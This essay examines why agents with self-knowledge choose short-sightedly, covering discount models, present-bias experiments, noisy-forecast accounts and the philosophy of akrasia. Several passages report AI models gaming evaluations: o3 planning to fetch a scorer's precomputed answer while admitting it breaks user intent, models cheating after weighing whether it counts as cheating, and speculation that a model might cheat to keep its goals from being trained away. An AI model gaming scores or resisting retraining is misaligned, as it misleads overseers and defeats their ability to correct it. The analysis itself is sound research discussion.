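# Why agents with a self-model still act short-sightedly against their own interests

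## What it means to act against one's own interests

An agent acts short-sightedly when it takes a smaller gain now and gives up a larger one later. Economists have studied this mostly in saving, borrowing and addiction, and philosophers have argued since Plato about whether a person can knowingly do the worse thing. AI researchers now see it too, in systems that learn from rewards and in language models that can describe their own behavior. Ignorance explains much of it, but the cases where the agent has a fairly accurate picture of what it is about to do are harder to explain.

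Some users of payday loans, small and expensive loans that fall due on the borrower's next payday, are in that position. Allcott, Kim and colleagues surveyed customers of a large American lender for *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2020). On average, borrowers put their chance of borrowing again within eight weeks at 70 percent, and the actual figure was 74 percent. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, describes a similar case involving a language model. Asked to write fast code, OpenAI's o3 planned to fetch the answer that the scoring program had already computed. METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

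The resemblance is partly misleading, because the borrower forecast her own conduct, while o3 reported what somebody else wanted rather than what it judged best to do. The ten answers don't show that the shortcut went against o3's own goals, if it has any. Deciding whether either of them acted against its own interests requires some definitions.

### The basic terms

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently. Unlike a boulder rolling downhill, a commuter is an agent under this definition, because she would take another road if hers stopped leading to the office.

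A reward is a number that scores an outcome. For example, a chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Economists use the term "utility" for the corresponding measure of how much a person values an outcome. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, training adjusts the system to collect more reward. A model receives this reward only during training, so it gets none for a high score on one of METR's evaluations. METR treats cheating on those evaluations as evidence of what training reinforced earlier.

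A plan is a course of action that an agent decides on in advance, and it may include branches. For example, a borrower might plan to repay a loan on Friday and, if the car breaks down, to ask a relative for help before asking the lender.

The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each period of delay. Economists write it δ and reinforcement-learning researchers write it γ. A stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is worth r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + … today. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, the philosopher Callender imagines a man who wants two donuts tomorrow in exchange for one today. His factor is 0.5 per day, so a donut the day after tomorrow is worth a quarter of one now. At 0.99 per day, a reward keeps about 37 percent of its weight after a hundred days of delay, while at 0.5 it keeps about 3 percent after five. The factor therefore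 also limits the planning horizon, which is how many steps ahead an agent effectively looks when it evaluates an action.

A self-model is the information an agent has about itself and can use to describe or predict its own behaviour. For example, someone who shops in the morning because she knows she overspends when tired is using her self-model.

We can now define myopic behaviour precisely as giving up a larger later gain for a nearer one, as judged by the agent's own goals. Most of the difficulty lies in judging the choice by those goals.

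### Three levels of self-model

At the most basic level, an agent represents its own current state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this by adding a pattern associated with a concept, such as text in capitals, to a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text) and asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two older Anthropic models, detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time when the pattern was added at the layer and strength that worked best.

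Lindsey counts a model's report about its own state as successful only if the report is accurate and depends causally on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer because training taught it the sentence fails this causal requirement. The report also cannot depend on the state through text the model has already written, since a model could read its own output and draw the same conclusions as an outsider. The model must also register the state internally as its own before putting it into words, though Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this condition.

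Predicting one's own behaviour takes little insight. A payday borrower needs only to remember the past six months, and her sister could make the same forecast. But such predictions affect planning, which a mere report of one's state need not do, because an agent that plans several steps ahead has to make assumptions about its later choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) contrasts a naive agent, which assumes that its future self will weigh the options as it does today, with a sophisticated agent, which correctly anticipates how its weighing will change.

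An agent may also endorse a description of its values. This forms its self-concept, the part of its self-model that it would state as who it is and what it values. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. She may describe her values sincerely and also predict correctly that she will smoke tomorrow. METR found that models claim they would never cheat, and then cheat. Their claim is false as a prediction. Whether it is also empty as a statement of values depends on whether the professed value influences anything else the model does, which cannot be determined from the claim alone.

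### Five explanations for one act

Suppose a salesperson signs a doubtful contract in March, then loses a much larger order in June because the customer is angry about it. An observer who sees only the signature cannot tell which of five things happened.

| Explanation | The salesperson | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Steady impatience | She has always valued this month's income far above income three months off | Move both payoffs back by the same delay, and ask again as the dates approach: her ranking stays put |
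| Time inconsistency | In January she resolved to refuse such contracts; in March she wants this one | Record her ranking in advance and ask again when the early payoff is due, with nothing else changed: it flips |
| Akrasia | As she signs, she judges that refusing would be better overall | Ask for her overall judgement at the moment of a free choice: it favours the option she rejects |
| Planning error | She does not see that the June order depends on this customer | Supply the missing fact or calculation: she chooses differently |
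| Faithful pursuit of a badly specified reward | Her bonus counts signatures and ignores lost orders, and she is after the bonus | Repair the bonus rule: her choice follows it |

Unlike the other cases, steady impatience involves no mistake by the agent's own standards. An agent with a constant discount factor δ values a reward a at time t as δᵗa, and a reward b that comes k periods later as δᵗ⁺ᵏb. Dividing both by δᵗ leaves a and δᵏb, so which reward the agent prefers doesn't depend on t. In an example of Callender's, a person discounts by half each week, so she prefers $100 now to $110 next week, which is worth only $55 to her now. A week earlier, the same two rewards are worth $50 and $27.50 to her, so she already prefers the $100. She ends up with less money than a patient person, but when the date she planned for arrives, she never wants to change the plan.

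An agent whose discount rate falls with delay can reverse its own plans as a reward gets closer. Evans and colleagues divide a reward's value by one plus the delay in days. Their agent takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow. But it plans to wait for $110 in thirty-one days rather than take $100 in thirty, because the discounted values are about 3.44 and 3.23. On the thirtieth day, it takes the $100 instead. Callender traces the common view that only a constant rate avoids such reversals to a 1955 result by the economist Robert Strotz. On that view, a high rate is a matter of preference, but inconsistency is open to criticism because others can exploit it.

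Not everyone accepts this. Callender himself thinks that discounting at a varying rate is often rational. Greene takes the opposite side in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, defending the time neutralists, who regard any discounting for time as irrational. Their objection is to the impatient agent's standards, so it does not show that the agent fails to meet them.

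Testing for time inconsistency requires asking people to choose on two dates, but much of the literature has asked only once. A person who prefers $100 now to $110 next week, but $110 in five weeks to $100 in four, has not yet contradicted herself, because she may still choose the $110 when the fourth week comes. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) gave first-year students in Vancouver choices of this kind and asked them again four or five weeks later. More than half kept to their earlier ranking. About a quarter of these consistent students had nonetheless ranked near and distant pairs differently at the outset, while about half of the inconsistent students had not, so a single questionnaire would have misclassified students in both groups.

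Even observing choices at two dates may not be enough to show time inconsistency. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, consider agents who learn something between the two choices. If their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that options get worse the further they lie from the favourite, the data rule out time consistency only when the later ranking is always the reverse of the earlier one, which is rare. An experimenter who can put a price on the alternatives can still identify inconsistency.

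Akrasia means acting against a judgment you hold at the time, so the salesperson who has sincerely changed her mind by March is not akratic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives the philosopher Donald Davidson's three conditions for it: the agent acts intentionally, believes an alternative is open to her, and judges that the alternative would be better all things considered. Someone who picks chocolate mousse over dry cereal, even though she knows the cereal is healthier, meets the first two conditions but not the third if she thinks the mousse is better overall.

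R. M. Hare, who denied that akrasia is possible, explained apparent cases in two ways. Either the person could not have done otherwise, or she used "ought" in an "inverted-commas" sense, to report what most people would say. o3's "no" fits the second explanation, since METR had asked about the user's intention. To show that a judgement is the agent's own, one would look for its effects on other behaviour, such as precautions the agent gives something up to take. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that newer models described their own attempts at cheating as wrong less than half the time, in some cases perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Others explicitly considered whether an action would be cheating and went ahead.

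Planning errors, including misunderstanding the rules, are easy to confuse with impatience. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) fitted a model of choice to language models playing economic games, with one parameter for discounting and another for how often a player looks only one step ahead. A player that never looks past the next step chooses exactly as one with a discount factor of zero would. A low contribution to a common pot could therefore reflect impatience, a failure to plan ahead, or little concern for the partner. Distinguishing these explanations required varying the number of rounds, the stakes and the partner's strategy across 500 scenarios per game.

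People face the same ambiguity when they judge each other. Evans and colleagues showed subjects the path of someone who heads towards a vegetarian café but ends up in a donut shop on the way. Subjects who knew that the walker was well informed and usually preferred the café attributed the detour to temptation. Without that background, subjects favoured explanations in which the walker did not know of a closer donut shop, or just liked this one.

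A badly specified reward produces behaviour that looks self-defeating only to someone who knows what the reward was for. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes passing unit tests as a proxy for working code, and systems learn strategies that satisfy only the proxy. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. While training continues, fixing the scoring rule is a clean test of whether the flaw caused the behaviour. On a finished model, the same test can mislead because a habit from training may survive the fix. Sometimes the available evidence doesn't settle the cause. On one task that allowed only a few programming operations, models often used forbidden ones, and METR could not tell whether they had learned to break the rule for a better score or had forgotten it.

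### Yardsticks of an agent's interests

An interest here is a standard for scoring an agent's choices. It is disputed whether AI systems have interests in the moral sense, so that events can be good or bad for them, but one can ask whether a program defeats its own goals without knowing whether it experiences anything.

The standard presupposed by akrasia is the agent's judgement at the time of acting. By this standard, an agent acts against her own interests when she ranks another option higher while acting. Her judgements at other times do not count, so a borrower who sincerely thinks a loan is best when she takes it out meets the standard, even if she thought the opposite last week and will again next week.

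Judged by her long-run plan, an agent acts against her own interests when she departs from what she preferred for a date while that date was still far off. Allcott and colleagues use this standard in their analysis of payday lending and call it common but somewhat controversial. It is not obvious why her earlier preferences should outrank the ones she has when the day arrives. The choice of standard affects policy. Limits on repeat borrowing help borrowers in some of their simulations, but they expect that most regulation would look worse under a different standard.

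Total undiscounted reward over a whole run is a suitable measure of a reinforcement-learning agent's interests, because someone has specified its reward. An agent that discounts future reward steeply at a constant rate scores badly on this measure, and the designer who chose the low discount factor may have reason to regret it. It is much less clear what to add up for a person, or for a language model whose training is over.

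Stated values are easy to collect but unreliable, and even simple choices can be a poor guide to what an agent will do later. The three language models that Abels and colleagues tested gave a partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in one-off allocation tasks, but almost none when they played games.

An agent might also see continuing to exist, or not being modified, as in its interest. For AI systems, this is the most speculative of these standards. METR raises the possibility that a model with unwanted objectives would cheat in training to keep them from being trained away.

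One act can serve some of these standards and damage others. For example, a model in training might say it values honest work, then get a coding task with tests it can pass by cheating. Cheating would raise its total reward but violate its stated values. Because training reinforces whatever scores well, it would also make the model more likely to cheat next time, a change that conflicts with those values. An honest attempt would be consistent with them in the moment, but it would score lower, so training would then make the model less likely to be honest.

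## How present bias overturns plans

A person may decide in January to repay a loan in March, then renew it when March comes, even though she has learned nothing new. Economists attribute such reversals to how people weight rewards by their delay. A discount function w(t) gives the weight of a reward t periods away, with w(0) = 1 for an immediate reward. The function's shape determines whether an agent's ranking of two future rewards stays the same as the rewards get closer.

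### Three discount functions

Exponential discounting applies the same factor δ to every period of delay, so w(t) = δᵗ. Strotz showed in 1955 that this is the only discount function that keeps plans stable for a person who reapplies it each day.

Today, she values a unit of reward at date t + k at w(t + k)/w(t) times a unit at date t. Once date t arrives, she values it at w(k) times a unit she can have at once. If those two numbers differ, she will reverse her ranking of some smaller reward at date t and larger reward at date t + k, where the ratio of the smaller to the larger lies between the two numbers. To rule out every reversal, she needs w(t + k) = w(t) × w(k) for all t and k. If w(1) = δ, then w(2) = δ², w(3) = δ³ and so on.

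The condition that she applies the same discount function each day matters, because without it a person can discount non-exponentially and still keep her plans. Suppose she counts rewards in December double, whether she is looking ahead from June or from November. Her weights are attached to calendar dates, so they don't change as the dates approach.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued in the 1970s that people and animals discount future rewards hyperbolically. The usual formula is V = A/(1 + kD), where V is the discounted value, A the amount, D the delay and k the strength of impatience. The agent in the earlier example from Evans and colleagues used this formula with k = 1 per day. A hyperbola falls steeply at first and then flattens, so an extra day's delay greatly reduces the value of a reward due tomorrow but barely changes the value of one due next month.

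David Laibson's 1997 model gets a similar effect with less machinery. Harvard Magazine's *Purse Strings of the Heart* credits Strotz's article with inspiring Laibson's interest in failures of self-control, and the formula itself goes back to work by Phelps and Pollak in 1968. An agent values a stream of outcomes x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on at

u(x₀) + β[δu(x₁) + δ²u(x₂) + …],

where u is the utility of each outcome. With β equal to 1, this is exponential discounting. With β below 1, everything that is not immediate loses the same extra fraction of its weight, and this is what economists mean by present bias. The model is also known as quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

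Suppose an agent can choose between 100 on day 30 and 120 on day 31. The table shows how much three kinds of agent value each option on three different days, with the value of the 100 listed first.

| Judged on | Exponential, δ = 0.9 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | β–δ, with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 4.24 and 4.58: wait | 3.23 and 3.75: wait | 70 and 84: wait |
| Day 27 | 72.9 and 78.7: wait | 25 and 24: take the 100 | 70 and 84: wait |
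| Day 30 | 100 and 108: wait | 100 and 60: take the 100 | 100 and 84: take the 100 |

The exponential agent is impatient, discounting a reward by a tenth for each day of delay, but she never changes her mind. The hyperbolic agent gives up her plan on day 27, three days before any money is available. The β–δ agent keeps to hers until the morning of day 30. The 100 is then immediate, so the factor of 0.7 no longer applies to it, but it still applies to the 120. Her long-run discount factor is 1, so by her own earlier standard she loses 20 and gains nothing by taking the money sooner.

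The size of β determines which offers lead an agent to reverse her plan. With δ = 1, she reverses it whenever the later reward is larger than the earlier one but less than 1/β times as large. This covers premiums for waiting of up to 43 percent at β = 0.7, but only up to about 5 percent at β = 0.95, so an agent with the higher β would wait for the 120.

### How small reversals add up

Losses from present bias can grow when the same choice recurs every day. *Inconsistent Planning* (Dementiev, Fomin and Ignatiev, 2021) adapts an example by the economist George Akerlof. Bob has reviews to write by Friday and plans to do them on Monday. Suppose the reviews take six hours, each day offers a distraction that takes two, and Bob gives future hours half the weight of today's. Writing the reviews now feels like six hours, while a distraction today and the reviews tomorrow feels like 2 + 3 = 5, so he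 puts them off. He makes the same calculation on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. By the time he finishes on Friday, he has spent fourteen hours, eight on distractions and six on the reviews. With later deadlines, the total could grow without limit.

Each morning Bob sincerely intends to start the next day, as a naive agent would. His estimates of the hours are right throughout.

Present bias can also make someone start a task and then abandon it, which may be worse than never starting. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Fomin and Strømme, 2019) describes a student considering a week-long course. Passing is worth 59 to him, and the easiest plan takes 46 units of effort: 6 on the first day and 10 on each of the other four. He weights today's effort three times as heavily as later effort, so his β is one third. On the first day the course seems to require 18 + 40 = 58 units, just under 59, so he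 enrols.

On the second day, the original plan feels like 30 + 30 = 60 units of work. A lighter schedule, with 6 units today and 16 on a later day, feels like only 54, so he switches to it. On the third day he postpones more work in the same way. On the last day, the remaining 21 units feel like 63, and he drops out. He has worked for several days and gets no grade, even though each day he chose the option that looked best by that day's weights.

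### Measuring β

These examples assume values of β far below 1. Whether experiments find such low values in real people depends heavily on what the experimenter offers them.

In an experiment published in 1998, Read and van Leeuwen asked employees of firms in Amsterdam to choose a snack for delivery a week later. When the time came, the experimenters let them choose again, and many who had picked something healthy now took something unhealthy. Random changes of taste would have moved people in both directions, so the lopsided shift looks like present bias. Hunger also played a part, since people who were hungry when they first chose picked more unhealthy snacks, which suggests that they had trouble imagining an appetite different from their current one.

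Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) tested for present bias with tedious work instead of money in *Working over Time*. Participants divided tasks between an earlier and a later date, first in advance and again when the earlier date arrived. A present-biased worker will move tasks to the later date when asked the second time. Work suits this test better than money because nobody can store it or lend it out, so the unpleasantness falls on the day of the work. Participants showed considerably more present bias about effort than about money, where their choices showed very little inconsistency over time.

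*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. In every experiment, participants split a budget between a sooner and a later date at a stated interest rate. Varying the dates and rates lets researchers estimate β, δ and the curvature of utility together. About 77 percent of the estimates of β were below 1.

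The average depends on how the studies are weighted. When Imai and colleagues gave the most precise estimates the most weight, the average was 0.99. When they allowed for real differences between studies, it was 0.95 overall, 0.98 for money and 0.88 for effort. The money figure is not statistically distinguishable from 1, and the effort figure is based on 24 estimates from nine studies.

Publication bias could push these averages down. If researchers tend not to publish results that show no present bias, the imprecise studies that do get published will tend to report low values of β, because only a large effect reaches statistical significance in a small sample. Imai and colleagues regressed each estimate on its standard error and found this pattern. Extrapolating the regression to a perfectly precise study gives a β of 1.00 overall and 0.99 for effort, which would mean no present bias. Two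 other correction methods gave 0.90 and 0.93 for effort and about 0.99 for money. Imai and colleagues conclude that over-reporting of present bias is modest, which seems reasonable, although whether any present bias remains for effort depends on the choice of correction.

A newer and larger review, *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025), combined 86 studies and found a stronger effect. After correcting for selective reporting, the review estimates β at 0.938 for money (95 percent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For other rewards, β is 0.750 (interval 0.643 to 0.857), with no sign of selective reporting. Within that second group, present bias was weaker for effort than for rewards such as real consumption.

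In the example above, an agent with β = 0.938 values the 120 at about 113 on day 30, so she waits for it. An agent with β = 0.750 values it at only 90 and takes the 100. The table's value of 0.7 is plausible for things people consume directly, but it would be extreme for money.

Even the effort experiments may understate the bias. Experimenters often carry out only one of a participant's many choices, picked at random, so each choice will probably have no consequence. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made just before the work. He found far greater present bias when the immediate consequence was certain. If this holds up, estimates from experiments with randomly selected choices are too close to 1, the value that means no present bias.

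### Why questions about money mislead

Asking people to choose between 100 now and 120 later can mismeasure present bias, though most researchers used this method for decades. Models of present bias concern when people experience something, and people don't necessarily spend money when they receive it. A woman with 500 in the bank who badly wants an expensive dinner tonight can choose the 120 and pay for dinner from her savings, so her choice hides her present bias. Another woman with no present bias may take the 100 because her rent is due on Friday.

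The answers can also reflect concerns unrelated to present bias. Participants may prefer immediate cash because they doubt that next month's payment will arrive, or because collecting it may require another trip to the laboratory. Some experimenters hand out their business cards to build trust, and pay half of the participation fee on each date so that both dates require the same effort. Imai and colleagues regard these two problems as minor in most well-run experiments.

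Experiments with money may also understate present bias, because a payment "today" can come too late to count as immediate. In the studies of money that Imai and colleagues reviewed, estimated present bias was stronger when participants received the early payment by the end of the session than when it could come at any time that day. They also mention an experiment by Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours substantially reduced present bias. Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020), in *How soon is now?*, sent payments to the phones of 494 participants in Kenya, either straight after the session or at the close of the business day. They found strong evidence of present bias about money, with estimates of β as low as 0.902.

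Studies that question people only once can also mistake other effects for present bias. Researchers plot how the value of a payment falls as the delay grows, and fit β to the curve. They treat a steep initial drop followed by a flat stretch as present bias, but if something else gives the curve the same shape, the estimate of β will include its effect.

### Patient agents with noisy forecasts

Poor foresight is one possible explanation for short-sighted choices. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) describes an agent who foresees the future poorly but does not discount it at all. This explanation is a rival to Laibson's own β–δ model.

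The agent has to estimate how good a future event will be, and she does it by imagining the event. This produces a signal s, which equals the true value u plus random noise. She also has a prior, meaning what she knows about events of that kind in general, with mean μ and variance σᵤ². If the noise for an event t periods away has variance σₜ², and both distributions are normal, then her best estimate is

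μ + w(t)(s − μ), where w(t) = 1/(1 + σₜ²/σᵤ²).

The weight w(t) measures how much she should trust her imagination. If the signal has no noise, w(t) is 1 and she relies on the signal alone. If the noise has the same variance as the events themselves, w(t) is one half. Distant events are harder to imagine, so the noise variance σₜ² grows with t and w(t) falls.

Suppose the prior mean is zero. Her average estimate of an event worth u is then w(t) × u, the same expression a discounter uses. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, w(t) becomes 1/(1 + αt), which is the hyperbolic formula with α in place of k. If instead her estimates of the present have no noise and her estimates of all future dates are equally noisy, the result is the β–δ model with δ = 1. A noise variance of about 43 percent of the prior variance gives β = 0.7, and on average such an agent reproduces the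 last column of the table above, including the reversal.

Gabaix and Laibson also describe a driver who sees a pothole ahead. Swerving costs her 2 and hitting the hole will cost 4. Potholes usually cost about 1, with a variance of 1, and at this distance her view has a noise variance of 9. She therefore gives what she sees a weight of one tenth, and on average expects a cost of 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3. Because this is less than the cost of swerving, she drives on and hits the hole. Her mistake comes from her noisy view of the pothole and is not evidence that she cares less about future damage.

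The reversal on day 30 means something different here, because the agent has learned more about one of the options since day 0. She now sees the 100 clearly but still has only a noisy estimate of the 120. Among the five explanations of the salesperson's contract, this is a planning error. Strack and Taubinsky warn that learning between two choices can look like time inconsistency, and this applies directly to her. She would also not want to restrict her later choices, because she expects to know more when she makes them.

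An economist who sees only her choices could easily miss this. Gabaix and Laibson prove that someone who fits a standard discounting model to the data will recover w(t) and mistake it for her time preference. But the two accounts make different predictions in some cases. Suppose dinners out are usually worth 1 to her, but next month's will be worth only a half. The further off that dinner is, the closer her estimate of it is to the usual 1, so delay makes it look better to her, which can never happen to a pleasant event under an ordinary discount function.

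In a second version of the model, the limit is computing effort. A future event has N features, and the agent can imagine only some of them. If she imagines n, her response to the event's true value shrinks to n/N. Suppose an event has 10 features, imagining each one t days ahead takes t mental steps, and she can take at most 60 steps. She can imagine all ten features of an event six days away, but only two features of an event thirty days away, so the later event gets a weight of 0.2. Beyond six days, her weights are inversely proportional to the delay, again much like a hyperbola. More computing capacity makes her look more patient.

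An experiment by Blanchard and Hayden, which Gabaix and Laibson cite, fits this account well. Monkeys facing an abstract choice on a screen behaved as if they discounted rewards by 10 percent per second, but they hardly discounted at all when a choice with the same timing was presented as a foraging problem. If the steep discounting were a fixed preference, it should have appeared in both tasks. Gabaix and Laibson still expect noise to operate alongside real present bias.

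### The same curve with no delay

When a printed offer promises 120 in a month, people have little to forecast about the amount, but they still have to work out what it is worth to them now, and they may do that badly. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested this in *Complexity and Time* by removing time from the problem.

In one experiment, 500 people answered ordinary questions about delayed money and also valued payments that the experimenters would "shrink" a given number of times and then pay out at once. Each step left 96 percent of the previous amount, so a $50 payment is worth $30.64 after 12 steps and $1.62 after 84. The questions about shrinking payments involve no waiting, so impatience cannot affect the answers, and each has a correct answer that makes the participant the most money.

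The participants undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and greatly overvalued payments that had shrunk many times. Expressed as discount rates, these valuations follow the hyperbolic pattern. With real delays, the implied annual rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year. In the version without delays, it fell by 4.8 points, 86 percent as much. Participants also tended to answer matching questions similarly in the two versions, with a correlation of 0.34. When Enke and colleagues fitted the β–δ model to the answers about shrinking payments, they obtained β = 0.85. In most studies this would be taken as clear present bias, but here it can only reflect mistakes, because the payments were not delayed.

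This seems to happen because people who find a calculation hard respond too little to its inputs, so they treat one step too much like several and 84 steps too much like a few dozen. In a separate experiment on delayed payments, Enke and colleagues asked participants how sure they were of their valuations and repeated some of the questions. In choices where participants reported no doubt and answered consistently, impatience fell over longer delays only about a tenth as much as in the rest. Writing amounts or dates as sums to be solved within 25 seconds made this fall stronger.

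But an agent overturns its plan because it becomes more impatient when the earlier option is immediate, not because of the shape of the curve. The complexity account fails to explain this added impatience. Enke and colleagues compared choices between now and later with choices in which both dates were several months further away. With real delays, moving the dates lowered implied annual impatience by about 3 to 4 percentage points. In the shrinking version, the corresponding change raised it by nearly 4 points. The effect of immediacy was also no larger among people who doubted their answers. Enke and colleagues conclude that this effect reflects true present bias and that, for money, it is much smaller than estimates from the curve suggest.

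These comparisons were still made on a single day, and Halevy's students showed how such answers can misclassify people. The effort experiments are stronger evidence because the same worker faces the same division of tasks twice, so an arithmetic error should affect both answers alike. Poor foresight remains a possible explanation, since a worker may not know on Monday how tired she will feel on Thursday.

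### What better forecasting would change

Plans may also fail because patience varies at random. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) models a borrower whose preferences are consistent over time but whose discount factor varies randomly. She may overestimate how often she will be patient, and so make plans that she later turns out to be too impatient to follow. In a limiting case, the model coincides with that of a fully naive present-biased borrower. But it also allows the borrower to have correct beliefs about her future patience, so accurate self-prediction does not by itself rule out variable patience.

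The accounts give different answers when the agent gets better at forecasting.

| Account | Behaviour on day 30 | Effect of better forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias | She takes the 100 because it is immediate | She knows exactly what the 120 will be worth and still takes the 100 |
| Noisy forecasts (Gabaix and Laibson) | She takes the 100 because she sees the 120 less clearly | She discounts less, and with full information not at all |
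| Complexity (Enke and colleagues) | She misjudges the cost of waiting, as she would on any other day | Little changes unless the valuation itself becomes easier |
| Random patience (Chatterjee and Garrett) | She takes the 100 if her patience is low that day | She predicts her impatient days better but is still impatient on them |

Several studies suggest that noise or complexity accounts for part of human impatience. Gabaix and Laibson describe an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people who had an hour to think before dividing work between now and later chose more patiently than people who had to decide at once. In a field study by Liebman and Luttmer, older workers learned how much their pensions would grow if they claimed them later, and their labour supply rose by four percentage points over the following year. Enke and Graeber, in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*,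 found that people who worried about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. That makes sense if they doubted their own valuations, since people who simply preferred to have the money now would have less reason to listen.

None of this rules out real present bias. An hour's wait gives a person time to think, but it may also let a temptation fade. *Working over Time* found that participants who showed more present bias about work were more likely to want a binding restriction on their later choices. An agent whose only problem was noisy forecasts would never want one. Gabaix and Laibson reply that most experiments find only weak demand for such restrictions and little willingness to pay for them.

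If both mechanisms operate in the same person, their effects multiply. An agent who gives the 120 a total weight of 0.7 on day 30 might have a true β of 0.875 and a forecasting weight of 0.8. Perfect foresight would then raise the total to 0.875, making the 120 worth 105 to her, and she would wait. If β were instead 0.8 and the forecasting weight 0.875, perfect foresight would raise the total only to 0.8, making the 120 worth 96, and she would still take the 100. For this offer, better forecasting can get her to wait only if β is above about 0.83. Cheung and colleagues' estimate of β is above 0.83 for money and below it for other rewards, though either estimate could be too low if they counted some forecasting errors as present bias.

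## Akrasia and divided control of action

A present-biased agent may know exactly what the 120 will be worth to her and still take the 100 on day 30. The β–δ model specifies the weights that produce this choice, but not whether she believes it is best. She may believe it is, or she may take the 100 while believing that she should wait. Only the second case is akrasia, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether it ever happens.

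### Doing what one judges to be worse

An agent shows akrasia when she intentionally does B although she judges that A is better overall and is free to do A. This is puzzling because people weigh their options in order to decide what to do, so one would expect them to act on their conclusion. In Plato's *Protagoras*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Socrates denied that anyone who knows or even believes that a better course is open will continue on a worse one. He compared near pleasures to near objects, which look larger than distant ones of the same size, and thought that people who give in to them have misjudged their size. On this view, every apparent case of akrasia is a planning error, much like that of Gabaix and Laibson's driver at the pothole.

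Aristotle partly agreed, but he didn't think the person simply lacked the knowledge. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he distinguished having knowledge from using it. A man who is asleep or drunk still has what he learned but can't use it, and Aristotle thought strong desire could put people in a similar state. Someone might know that sweet food is bad for her and fail to apply this to the cake in front of her. Even if she said the cake was bad for her, that wouldn't show she was using the knowledge, because a drunk man can recite verses by Empedocles without understanding them.

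Hare denies that akrasia is possible, and his argument starts from the purpose of "ought" judgements. On his view, when I judge that I ought to do A, I am answering the question "What shall I do?", and my answer amounts to a command to myself. Someone who sincerely accepts a command to act now, and is able to obey it, does so. He concludes that anyone who could have done A but did B never fully judged that she ought to do A.

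The philosopher J. L. Austin described a case that fits neither account well. A college serves an ice-cream dessert cut into one portion per diner, and Austin takes two. He doesn't lose control of himself or snatch at the food, and he may know quite well that he is going against his principles.

In 1970 Davidson tried to make room for such people. He traced the puzzle to two principles that are plausible on their own:

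1. An agent who believes she is free to do A or B, and intentionally does one of them, does the one she wants more.
2. An agent who judges A better than B wants to do A more.

Together the two principles imply that nobody intentionally does B while judging A better. Davidson was nonetheless certain that people act akratically, and he kept both principles by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. "In light of everything I have considered, A is better" relates an action to a set of reasons, while "A is better" is unconditional. Similarly, a detective can judge that all the evidence so far points to one suspect without concluding that the suspect is guilty. Davidson's akratic agent judges A better in light of all her reasons but never draws the unconditional conclusion, and the second principle links only that conclusion to what she wants. She therefore doesn't contradict herself, but she violates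 what Davidson called the principle of continence, which requires an agent to do whatever she judges best on all the available reasons.

Many philosophers think Davidson's account leaves out the most troubling cases. Michael Bratman imagined Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he doesn't: "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Davidson has to say that Sam has not really concluded that abstaining is better, but nothing in the story suggests this.

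Alfred Mele rejects the second principle instead. He argues that a want can move a person more strongly than her own evaluation warrants, especially when the reward seems close. This easily explains Sam's case, but if a desire out of proportion to her judgement caused her to act, it is less clear that she acted freely. If she couldn't help it, her action was compulsive. Mele's account therefore needs independent evidence that she could have resisted, such as her resisting the same drink when the stakes are a little higher.

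### When the judgement changes as well

Mele's view suggests two ways to read β. It may affect the agent's judgement. On day 30 she then thinks the 100 is worth 100 and the 120 only 84, and sincerely concludes that she should take the 100. She has changed her mind since day 0, so she is no more akratic than the salesperson who changed hers before signing the contract, even if she regrets the choice on day 31. Or β may affect only how strongly each option attracts her. She then judges that 120 is better than 100, but the 100 attracts her with a strength of 100 and the 120 with a strength of only 84, so she acts against her judgement. Her choices are the same in both cases, so a preference reversal alone is not evidence of akrasia.

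Richard Holton argued in 1999 that weakness of will, as ordinary people understand it, is revising a resolution too readily, not acting against one's judgement. By his definition, a resolution is an intention that someone forms in order to hold out against inclinations she expects to have later. If she resolves on Monday to run five miles on Tuesday because she expects to feel lazy, she is weak-willed if she then skips the run out of laziness, but not if she skips it because she broke her leg that morning. Whether she revised a resolution too readily depends partly on what she ought to have done, so it can't be settled from a record of her behaviour alone.

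Combining Holton's distinction with the two readings of β gives four ways of taking the 100 on day 30.

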